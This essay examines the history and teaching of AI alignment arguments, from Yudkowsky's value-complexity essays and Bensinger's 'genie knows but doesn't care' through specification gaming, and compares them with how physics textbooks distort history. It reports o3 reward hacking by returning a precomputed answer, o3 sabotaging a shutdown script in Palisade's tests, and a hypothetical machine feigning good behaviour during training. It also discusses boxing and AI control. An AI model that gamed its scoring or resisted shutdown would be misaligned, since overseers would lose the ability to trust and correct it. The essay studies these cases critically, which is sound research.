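Early comments on *Value is Fragile* include an objection based on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue scored positions with a function of about 8,000 parts. Engineers who lost the whole function could rebuild something just as good if they knew the aim was to win at chess. The objection holds that human values are also details that serve some simpler purpose. Another reader answered that if Deep Blue had loved each of the 8,000 parts for its own sake, losing them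 would have been a disaster for it, whatever its programmers wanted. That is a good reply, since people don't value friendship only because it once helped their ancestors have children.

Another reader thought Yudkowsky had not gone far enough, because people's values vary and a future built on some average of them might still horrify many people. Wei Dai suggested that many human values would probably survive if no single AI dominated the future. The essay's argument is strongest for one machine that optimises very hard and has no rivals.

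Yudkowsky's conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the short version of his *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, drew advice from these essays. He wrote that the problem of Friendly AI has a solution but not a simple one. He was already recommending that an AI learn in detail the human values that people cannot write down, and build on them.

### The genie that knows but does not care

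Richard Loosemore objected to stories of this kind, arguing that a machine that confused human pleasure with a permanent drip of dopamine would be too confused about everything else to become dangerous. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, answered Loosemore in 2013 in "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, probably better than they did. But he expected it to develop from a much simpler program, the "seed", whose goal the makers had written. The seed could not yet understand an instruction like "be friendly", so they would have to spell it out in code. If they made a small mistake, the superintelligence would later understand the mistake but have no reason to correct it. They also couldn't ask the superintelligence for help, because it would not exist when they wrote the seed.

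Bensinger claimed both that people cannot write down their values and that a clever machine may understand those values without being motivated by them. He also assumed that machines would become good at understanding people only after somebody had set the machines' goals. Yudkowsky had touched on motivation in 2009, when he denied that a paperclip maximiser would notice that its goal was wrong and rewrite it. Neither man predicted that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

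### Did GPT-4 count against the old argument?

The researcher Matthew Barnett thought that language models were evidence against the argument. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he accepted that people at MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and had always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he pointed out that they had also thought it would be hard to produce a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is, a task they called value identification.

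Understanding human values is not enough for a machine to give its designers such a function, since it might lie to them or stay silent. GPT-4 answered moral questions openly, and about as sensibly as an ordinary person. Barnett expected later models to answer them well enough for developers to use the answers as the function. Developers would still have to get an AI to act on those answers, but they would no longer have to write the function themselves.

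The Kolmogorov complexity of human values, *K(V)*, may be enormous. But *K(V | M)*, the length of the shortest program that specifies them when a language model *M* is already available, could be tiny, because the program would only need the instruction "ask *M* what is good". A reader summarised Barnett's argument in roughly this way in the discussion under his post, and Barnett accepted the summary.

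He had good evidence that MIRI had considered this part difficult. In 2016 Soares wrote that extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the enchanted broom from *Fantasia* as fairly realistic for a fictional AI, and said the first difficulty was that its goal left out other things Mickey Mouse cared about. The broom fails because its goal is badly written, and it has no hidden purpose of its own.

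Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict people's approval. He said the important problem was getting values into a machine's preferences, and that having them in its predictions helped only a little, like having very smooth ball bearings when trying to build a perpetual motion machine. In his view, the complexity of values still mattered because developers had to get a great deal of detail into the machine's preferences and didn't know how to do that.

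Another defender of MIRI's view remarked that "phone a random person and ask what is good" is also a very short program, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Critics of the comparison answered that a person on the telephone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes it. That seems right, but it doesn't address what happens when a much stronger system searches for plans that the model will approve. As with a wish, the stronger system may find a plan that scores well for a reason nobody intended.

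### Does reality correct a bad preference?

The most useful part of the discussion was about why an AI would learn facts more reliably than it would learn to care about human welfare. A commenter on MIRI's side wrote that "reality bites back" when a machine has false beliefs. If a machine reasons badly about chemistry, it will make wrong predictions and training will correct it, but it can predict chemistry well without valuing human welfare.

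A reader, 1a3orn, objected that training can punish bad conduct just as it punishes bad predictions. If developers fill half of the training examples with moral choices and grade the answers, training pushes the model to learn good behaviour as much as it pushes it to learn facts. This describes ordinary practice quite well, since RLHF and similar methods push models towards behaviour that people like.

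The reply was to imagine a machine that privately wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Suppose its makers train it to produce diamonds, and it comes to believe that producing diamonds is the best way to get its digits. It will do as well in training as a machine that really wants to produce diamonds. The example shows that good behaviour in training can't prove what a machine wants, but it doesn't show that such machines are likely. Their likelihood depends on what training tends to produce, and the commenters had very little evidence about that.

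Another reader asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them. For a model that produces text, predicting a helpful answer and giving one are almost the same thing. Vojta Kovarik conceded that current models care about our preferences in some sense, but thought the real difficulty was getting powerful AIs to care robustly. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could, without relying on extra filters, make models that nobody could talk out of their rules.

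### What the old texts support

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He said that people were misrepresenting the essay as a prediction that machines would not understand human values, and that its example was not literally about AI. One reader, reviewing Barnett's post, found it implausible to deny that the story is a parable about AI. The essay begins by sorting genies by whether any wish is safe, and much of its audience had come to read about intelligent machines.

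Yudkowsky is right that the pump does not misunderstand the wish, because it cannot receive sentences at all. But the early texts also support Barnett's narrower point, since they present writing down values as a serious obstacle. Barnett later said that he had worded his post carelessly and that people had misread it in a predictable way. Much of the quarrel consisted of people denying that they had ever said an AI would fail to understand, which was not the point Barnett was making.

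The assumption about when machines would understand language has held up worst. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky called it well said. Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither of them expected machines to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. But he denied that they had ever thought solving language would solve much of alignment, and their published work supports him.

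Still, the change weakens Bensinger's 2013 argument. The programmers he described had to write a goal for a machine that couldn't understand it, while today's developers train systems that already understand ordinary requests. Developers can also ask these systems to judge one another's behaviour. They can't be sure that a trained system will act on its understanding, but they no longer have to start with a few lines of code and hope these cover everything people care about.

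### The story becomes specification gaming

Newcomers now usually learn the argument about wishes through specification gaming, with real systems in place of the genie. *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* (2020), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, has been a common course reading. One of its examples is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

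The robot example is better evidence than a story about a time machine, because it happened and other researchers can repeat it. But its lesson is narrower, because the designers could correct the mistake by changing one line of the reward, whereas Yudkowsky argued that for a large enough task the corrections would never end. A student who learns only the robot example may think specification gaming is just a kind of bug.

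The YouTube channel Rational Animations adapted the old story as a cartoon, *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023). A catalogue entry describes the video as explaining why people do not know how to make AIs follow complex human goals, so a wide audience was hearing that the story was about AI eight months before Yudkowsky's note. The channel later made "Specification Gaming: How AI Can Turn Your Wishes Against You", which BlueDot now assigns. That video's title still mentions wishes, but its examples come from machine learning.

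Introductions also divide the problem into outer alignment, which means giving a system the right objective, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to pursue the objective it was trained on. The robot arm is a failure of outer alignment, because it did what its designers rewarded.

The standard example of the other kind comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned to go right, which earned the same reward as long as the coin stayed at that end.

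By these definitions, the exploding building is a failure of outer alignment, because the pump does exactly what its settings require. Yudkowsky has objected to this description. Someone else invented the two terms years after his essay, and he does not think the problem divides cleanly into them. Using later terms for an earlier idea is not a mistake in itself, but it can change what the idea seems to be about.

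People now quote Bensinger's title, "the genie knows but doesn't care", as a slogan for inner alignment, meaning that an AI may understand the right goal and fail to adopt it. Barnett noticed that in the original essay the genie cares a great deal about the goal it was given, and follows it exactly. It is indifferent only to what its makers meant by the goal. The phrase originally described the problem of a badly written objective, but people now use it to describe a badly trained AI.

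### Models that understand and cheat anyway

By 2025 researchers could test some of these arguments on models that understood their instructions. In June, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which describes a task where OpenAI's model o3 had to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, and returned it instead of calculating anything.

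On a set of research-engineering tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs. On a larger set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087. METR thought the difference might be partly because o3 could see how its work would be scored in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 whether a user would want this kind of cheating, it answered no all ten times.

So o3 could accurately describe what people wanted, but it often did something else. This is the closest that experiments have come to a genie that knows and does not care. Training had probably rewarded o3 for passing tests, including some that it passed by cheating, and it had learned to pass tests. If so, the cause was an ordinary error in the objective, which the model's understanding did not correct. o3 need not have a secret goal to behave this way.

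Palisade Research, another non-profit, tested whether models would let someone turn them off. A model worked through simple mathematics problems. After the third, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The model could edit files on the computer, including the shutdown script. o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction about the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was asked to allow the shutdown.

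Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown took priority. When they told the models explicitly that the shutdown did, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. They took the resistance to be a failure of understanding after all. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade then tested more models and wordings in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs even when explicitly told not to.

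The large effect of wording does not fit the genie of 2013 very well, because the phrasing of a request should make little difference to how a machine with a fixed goal of its own behaves. But a developer who must find exactly the right sentence to make a model accept being turned off is in much the same position as the person with the Outcome Pump.

Agents in everyday use behave in similar ways. But a single incident, such as the gym booking Raghavan and Schneier describe, is not enough to tell whether the model knew its user would object.

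### The argument without a wish

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on the danger of badly written goals. They argue that developers don't write an AI's goals, but train a vast network until it behaves well. The network may end up with desires that only happened to coincide with good behaviour during training. Their main comparison is with evolution, which shaped people to have children and to like sweet food, but people went on to invent contraception and artificial sweeteners.

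MIRI had already used contraception in its technical agenda to show that a creature can understand the process that shaped it without adopting that process's purpose. The book thus keeps the claim that a machine may understand our values without being motivated by them. It relies much less on the claim that people cannot write their values down, the part of the argument that language models have weakened most.

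The philosopher William MacAskill's critical review of the book objected to its comparison with evolution, among other things. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms disagrees with MacAskill's overall conclusion but agrees that the comparison has limited value. The most basic difference, he writes, is that evolution was not trying to do anything. Developers have goals, and they can check a model's behaviour and change the training when they dislike the result. The book's defenders can answer that METR's model cheated although its developers did not want it to. But o3's cheating was also easy to notice, so developers can work on it.

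In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain more broadly that people who fear their work offer no standard argument for them to answer. They treat Yudkowsky as that community's central figure because no single text unites it. Their title also charges that no evidence could count against the story. This is partly fair, because if good behaviour can always be a disguise and bad behaviour is always a warning, no observation of a model's conduct will reassure anyone who believes the story.

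It is less fair to the older texts, which implied a testable prediction, that machines would not understand ordinary language until very late. Machines understood it early. The claim about motivation could also become testable if researchers learned to find a model's goals inside the network and check whether training had produced the intended ones.

### Minsky's theorem machine

One of the oldest examples in these introductions has also had a small test. Russell and Norvig report in their textbook that Minsky once suggested that an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which affects how the prime numbers are spread out. It suited the example because the goal sounds harmless and nobody knew how to reach it.

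Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude that summer to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved on a longstanding result about how many of the function's zeros lie where the hypothesis requires. According to Anthropic, it then offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them.

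Minsky imagined a machine with the single overriding goal of finding a mathematical proof and the power to seize whatever would help. It becomes dangerous when it cannot find the proof with the computers it has, so a failed attempt at a proof is a relevant test.

Claude stopped and reported a smaller result, as a system would if the theorem were a task it had been asked to attempt rather than its only goal. But Claude could hardly have taken over the world's computers, so its restraint is weak evidence about a machine with that ability.

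## Why do ideas drop out of courses, and does it matter?

Course authors have largely dropped CEV and the four types of AI, although nobody refuted either. Some lecturers still open with the Three Laws, which few people defend. An idea's merits are evidently a poor guide to its place in a course. There are at least five possible explanations, and they lead us to expect different things.

1. Rewriting after a revolution, as Kuhn described. Several ideas should disappear at about the same time, soon after a change of paradigm, and students should hear neither the old terms nor the reasons for giving them up.
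2. Refutation. Somebody should have made a successful objection before the idea disappeared, and its own supporters should have abandoned it.
3. Absorption under a new name. Courses should still teach the same danger, procedure or argument.
4. A change in the systems that courses are about. An idea should fade when its assumptions stop fitting the machines students will work on, and it could return if the machines change again.
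5. The wish to look respectable to a new audience. Odd words and forum essays should go first, and sober names and conference papers should replace them. Krueger's account of the term "AI safety" is an explanation of this sort.

| Idea | Best explanation | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | A new name, and weaker systems that people can test | Programmers might have put AI in sandboxes anyway |
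| Four types | Different systems, since one language model can fill several of the roles | Some people also avoided "genie" because it sounded unprofessional |
| CEV | None fits well: its author postponed it, and others chose an easier question | Why courses don't mention the postponement |
| Complexity of value | A new name, usually specification gaming | The new examples look like bugs that somebody can fix |
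| Three Laws | Refutation | Lecturers still teach them |

The timing is evidence against a single revolution. Christiano's narrower definition of alignment dates from 2018, two years before GPT-3, so capable language models can't have started the move away from CEV. Agent foundations disappeared from BlueDot's course gradually, between 2022 and 2025. A desire for respectability doesn't easily explain why the Three Laws are still taught, because lecturers who mainly wanted to look serious would be unlikely to begin with a science-fiction writer. The laws probably survive because they are short and famous.

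It is hard to tell when an idea in this field has been refuted. In a discussion under *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, johnswentworth (2022), an alignment researcher, wrote that nobody will prove beyond doubt that an approach fails, for the same reasons that nobody will prove that one works. He thought most researchers should ignore whatever looks unlikely to work, while one or two people look at it more closely. This is a sensible way to divide effort, but an idea dropped for this reason was only unlikely to work at the time, and its chances can change.

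### Were language models a revolution?

For Kuhn, a revolution begins when scientists who share a paradigm repeatedly fail to solve its puzzles. Alignment researchers probably had no shared paradigm. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2024), a chapter of a draft textbook, still called the field pre-paradigmatic, because researchers disagreed about its core problems and some thought other people's research hopeless. Researchers turned to language models because companies built a new kind of system, millions of people began to use it, and they could run experiments on it, not because they had failed to solve a puzzle.

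The old questions also still make sense. A student who has only worked with language models can understand what CEV was for and have an opinion about it. By contrast, Kuhn argues that Galileo's framework did not allow the question that Newton thought Galileo had answered. The shift in alignment looks more like a change of subject matter, as when doctors turn from one disease to another.

The best evidence for a revolution is that language models surprised people and that Bensinger's 2013 argument lost one of its premises, which was about when machines would understand ordinary requests. But Yudkowsky and Soares could restate their case without that premise, so language models mostly changed what researchers studied.

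A subject can even drop out of courses and return without anyone refuting it. Lessel (2026), in *On the Utility of Textbooks in Understanding the Renaissance of General Relativity*, traced the editions of the early textbooks on Einstein's theory of gravity. Most of them had several editions or reprints by 1925. No more appeared until the end of the Second World War, except for those of Einstein's own popular account and one reprint of a book by Arthur Eddington. Physicists had lost interest in the theory but had not disproved it. When interest revived, some of the old books returned, including Max von Laue's, which was first published in 1921 and had a new edition in the early 1950s.

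### Recent papers and rival histories

Lessel's history also weakens the link Kuhn made between textbooks and settled science. Between 1955 and the mid-1970s, physicists were questioning the foundations of general relativity, and nearly every leader of a major research centre published a textbook. Each book presented the theory in the way that suited its author's research. Students learned different accounts of what the theory was about, depending on which book they used.

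Among the books and courses on alignment, Hendrycks builds on safety engineering, Burden and colleagues on the study of extinction risk, and the Toronto course on idealised models of powerful AI. Their rival histories look more like the work of several schools recruiting at once than of a revolution's victors rewriting the past, because victors would have agreed on one version.

Many alignment courses also assign recent papers and forum posts where Kuhn expected a textbook, but a list of original sources can leave out the past as thoroughly as a textbook. Stanford's AI safety course, for example, is meant to focus mainly on "current solutions and their limitations through CS publications".

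Applicants for Harvard's 2025 course had to reproduce a recent paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in general. This homework helped decide who got a place, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant. Kuhn thought physics students absorb a paradigm by working through its model problems, and repeating a recent experiment could have much the same effect. He treated reliance on textbooks and neglect of history as parts of one system of training, but a course can evidently neglect history without using a textbook.

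### What course designers say

Course designers explain what they include more often than what they leave out. Boaz Barak, who taught the Harvard course, asked for advice on its content in July 2025. In *Call for suggestions*, he listed aims he called "somewhat conflicting". He wanted to cover many ways AI could go wrong, including malfunctions, surveillance, arms races and loss of control. He also wanted to discuss policy and to learn from software security, aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. A course with these aims has room for the engineering work that most origin stories omit, but little for abandoned proposals.

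Some topics are missing from a course because nobody was available to teach them, a practical reason that none of the five explanations covers. Barak's course relied heavily on guest lecturers, and a comment on *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) quotes his remark that speakers from OpenAI were easier for him to get. The commenter was surprised, having heard of other programmes that attracted speakers from across the field.

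Ngo notes that agent foundations is less closely connected to existing systems. This is the clearest reason any of these designers has given for doubting an older topic, and it supports the explanation that ideas dropped out because the systems changed. The Toronto instructor's preference for research papers over the field's online writings could reflect a wish for academic respectability, or just a wish for readable material. None of the courses compared earlier gives a reason for leaving out CEV or the four types.

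### What tidy history does to science students

Science teachers have argued for half a century about whether false history harms students. In 1974 the historian Stephen Brush published "Should the History of Science Be Rated X?" According to *Scientific Myth-Conceptions* (Allchin, 2003), Brush worried that students who learned how real scientists behave might not want to become scientists. By 2002 he had partly changed his mind, and thought at least some real scientists made good role models. Allchin pointed out that nobody knew whether heroic stories attract more students than they discourage. He had met students who complained that science was only for geniuses.

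In 1979 M. A. B. Whitaker gave the name "quasi-history" to the simplified and distorted stories in physics textbooks. Persson (2013), in *Evolution of quasi-history in a Physics Textbook*, followed one of these stories through thirteen editions of *University Physics*, published between 1949 and 2012. It concerns the light that a hot body gives off. Max Planck found the correct formula in 1900. In 1905 Lord Rayleigh and James Jeans arrived at a different one from older physics, in which the energy density at wavelength λ and temperature *T* is

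*u*(λ, *T*) = 8π*kT*/λ⁴

where *k* is a constant. As the wavelength shrinks, the energy grows without limit, which is impossible. In 1911 Paul Ehrenfest named this the "ultraviolet catastrophe".

The early editions of the textbook gave little history. The eighth, in 1992, was meant to make physics more human, and it told students that Rayleigh had tried and failed before Planck succeeded. The twelfth, in 2008, gave each episode its own heading. Planck was not in fact responding to the failure of the older physics, which physicists discovered only later. But the textbook's order makes sense to a student, because the older physics comes first and its failure shows why Planck's idea was needed.

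The false story entered the book some ninety years after Planck's work, so the author was not covering up a recent revolution. Persson thinks the author meant well and bent the history to fit a logical presentation. Alignment teachers have the same temptation. The account in which philosophers raise the worries and engineers then turn them into research problems is easy to follow, which would make it attractive even if it were wrong.

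Textbook authors also exaggerate breaks with the past. *Kelvin's clouds* (Passon, 2021) checked what textbooks and popular books say about a lecture of 1900 in which the physicist Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over the physics of heat and light. All thirteen quotations that Passon found were inaccurate in some way. Twelve said that one of the clouds was the problem of light from hot bodies, which Kelvin had not mentioned. Several writers claimed he called the clouds small, which he never did. The mistakes make it seem that physicists thought their work was nearly finished just before relativity and quantum theory arrived. Passon suggests that a simplistic reading of Kuhn may have encouraged these mistakes.

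The historian of physics Allan Franklin, whom Passon quotes, argues that inaccurate history "may serve a pedagogical purpose", since a physics book is meant to teach physics. But he also thinks teachers should know the accurate history and students should learn that science includes failures.

Allchin's strongest example of harm concerns the peppered moth. In the 1950s Bernard Kettlewell studied how well pale and dark moths survived in clean and polluted English woods, and his results became a standard illustration of natural selection. Textbooks show only these two forms, although Kettlewell also counted moths of intermediate colour, which made up 40 per cent or more of the population in some places. The creationist Jonathan Wells later treated such differences between the research and the textbook story as flaws in the evidence for evolution. Wells says he believed almost everything in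 his textbooks until he was a graduate student. He might well have rejected evolution anyway, and a single case can't show how common this reaction is.

Something similar could happen with boxing. A student who hears only that people playing an AI have talked their way out of the box may later learn how weak that evidence is and dismiss the whole argument, including the parts that do not depend on it.

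Not every false story does this kind of damage. Allchin (2004), in *Pseudohistory and Pseudoscience*, considers the story of the apple falling on Newton's head relatively harmless, and worries more about selective stories that mislead students about how science works. By this standard, Blank's unsupported claim about programmers in 1956 matters, because if it is false, students who hear it will wrongly believe that researchers spent decades trying to write rules like Asimov's and learned from experience that it could not work.

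### What the experiments measured

Some evidence suggests that accurate historical stories help students understand science. Dai and colleagues (2021) compared two treatments, one of which included a story about Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray work contributed to the discovery of DNA's structure. All the students answered a questionnaire about science before and after, and the researchers interviewed 27 of them. Most of those who were given the story improved significantly on two points it was meant to teach: that scientists use imagination and that society and culture influence their work. Women in this group also said the story had made them more confident about learning science.

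Earlier results were less consistent. *Effects of Historical Story Telling on Student Understanding of Nature of Science*, a 2019 study of undergraduates, attributes the inconsistency to the many different ways teachers had used history. Both studies examined what students believe about science, whereas Kuhn's claim was about how well scientists solve problems after an education that leaves history out. A questionnaire on scientific imagination cannot test that claim.

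There appears to be no direct evidence from alignment courses, since nobody seems to have compared students who learned about the old proposals with students who did not. Harvard's evaluation of Barak's course has 44 responses from 65 students. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. These ratings don't show whether the students could explain what was wrong with an oracle.

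### Should alignment students learn the old proposals?

Teachers have a good practical reason to leave these ideas out, which is that course time is limited. Ngo's seven weeks of reading and discussion came to about 25 hours, so even one hour on CEV would have taken up 4 per cent of the course. Science teachers in general have made the same choice, and Monk and Osborne (1997) wrote of the "notable failure" of arguments for including history in science lessons. Teachers who do include history can't easily satisfy historians. *The Quasi-History of Early Quantum Theory* (Passon, 2022) quotes a warning that people who accept only scholarly history in textbooks will in practice get no history.

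Old material can also mislead. Charbel-Raphaël reports that Alex Turner, the main author of a paper that proved a theorem about instrumental convergence, now considers the theorem a poor way to think about the problem. A student who learned it from an old syllabus would not know this. The four types could likewise mislead students who took them for a list of the machines that companies build.

Newcomers keep proposing the same ideas. johnswentworth, who had taught many of them, guessed that about 75 per cent of those who come from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. He wanted newcomers to get past such ideas faster by practising how to find holes in their own plans.

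Some of the ideas on johnswentworth's list are now widely used or taught. Training an AI on human feedback is routine, and courses teach several ways of using AI to supervise AI. He could reply that neither method is known to work on a superintelligence. But a newcomer in 2022 who had learned only that these were bad ideas might have stayed away from two of the busiest areas of research. One reader, evhub, objected at the time that the suggestions about using AI were reasonable directions, though each was a whole research topic and not yet a solution.

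Another reader, Radford Neal, worried that the accepted reason for rejecting an idea might be wrong. He thought newcomers would find it easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor. If he is right, students are better off reading the objection than hearing from a facilitator that a proposal failed.

Boxing is an example of what students could miss. Charbel-Raphaël's chapter teaches AI control, which includes physical or virtual constraints, monitoring and a switch to shut the system down. It reports an argument from Redwood Research, a research organisation, that monitoring may be enough for AIs of roughly human ability even if a superintelligence would have to be aligned. Someone who remembers only that boxes don't work may think this repeats an old mistake, because they don't know that the original argument against boxing assumed an AI whose output nobody could check.

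Teaching this need not take long. Allchin (2012) recommends teaching scientific errors together with the methods that deal with them, such as calibration for faulty instruments and randomisation for biased samples. An alignment course could give each old proposal a short paragraph stating the strongest objection to it and the kind of system that objection applies to.
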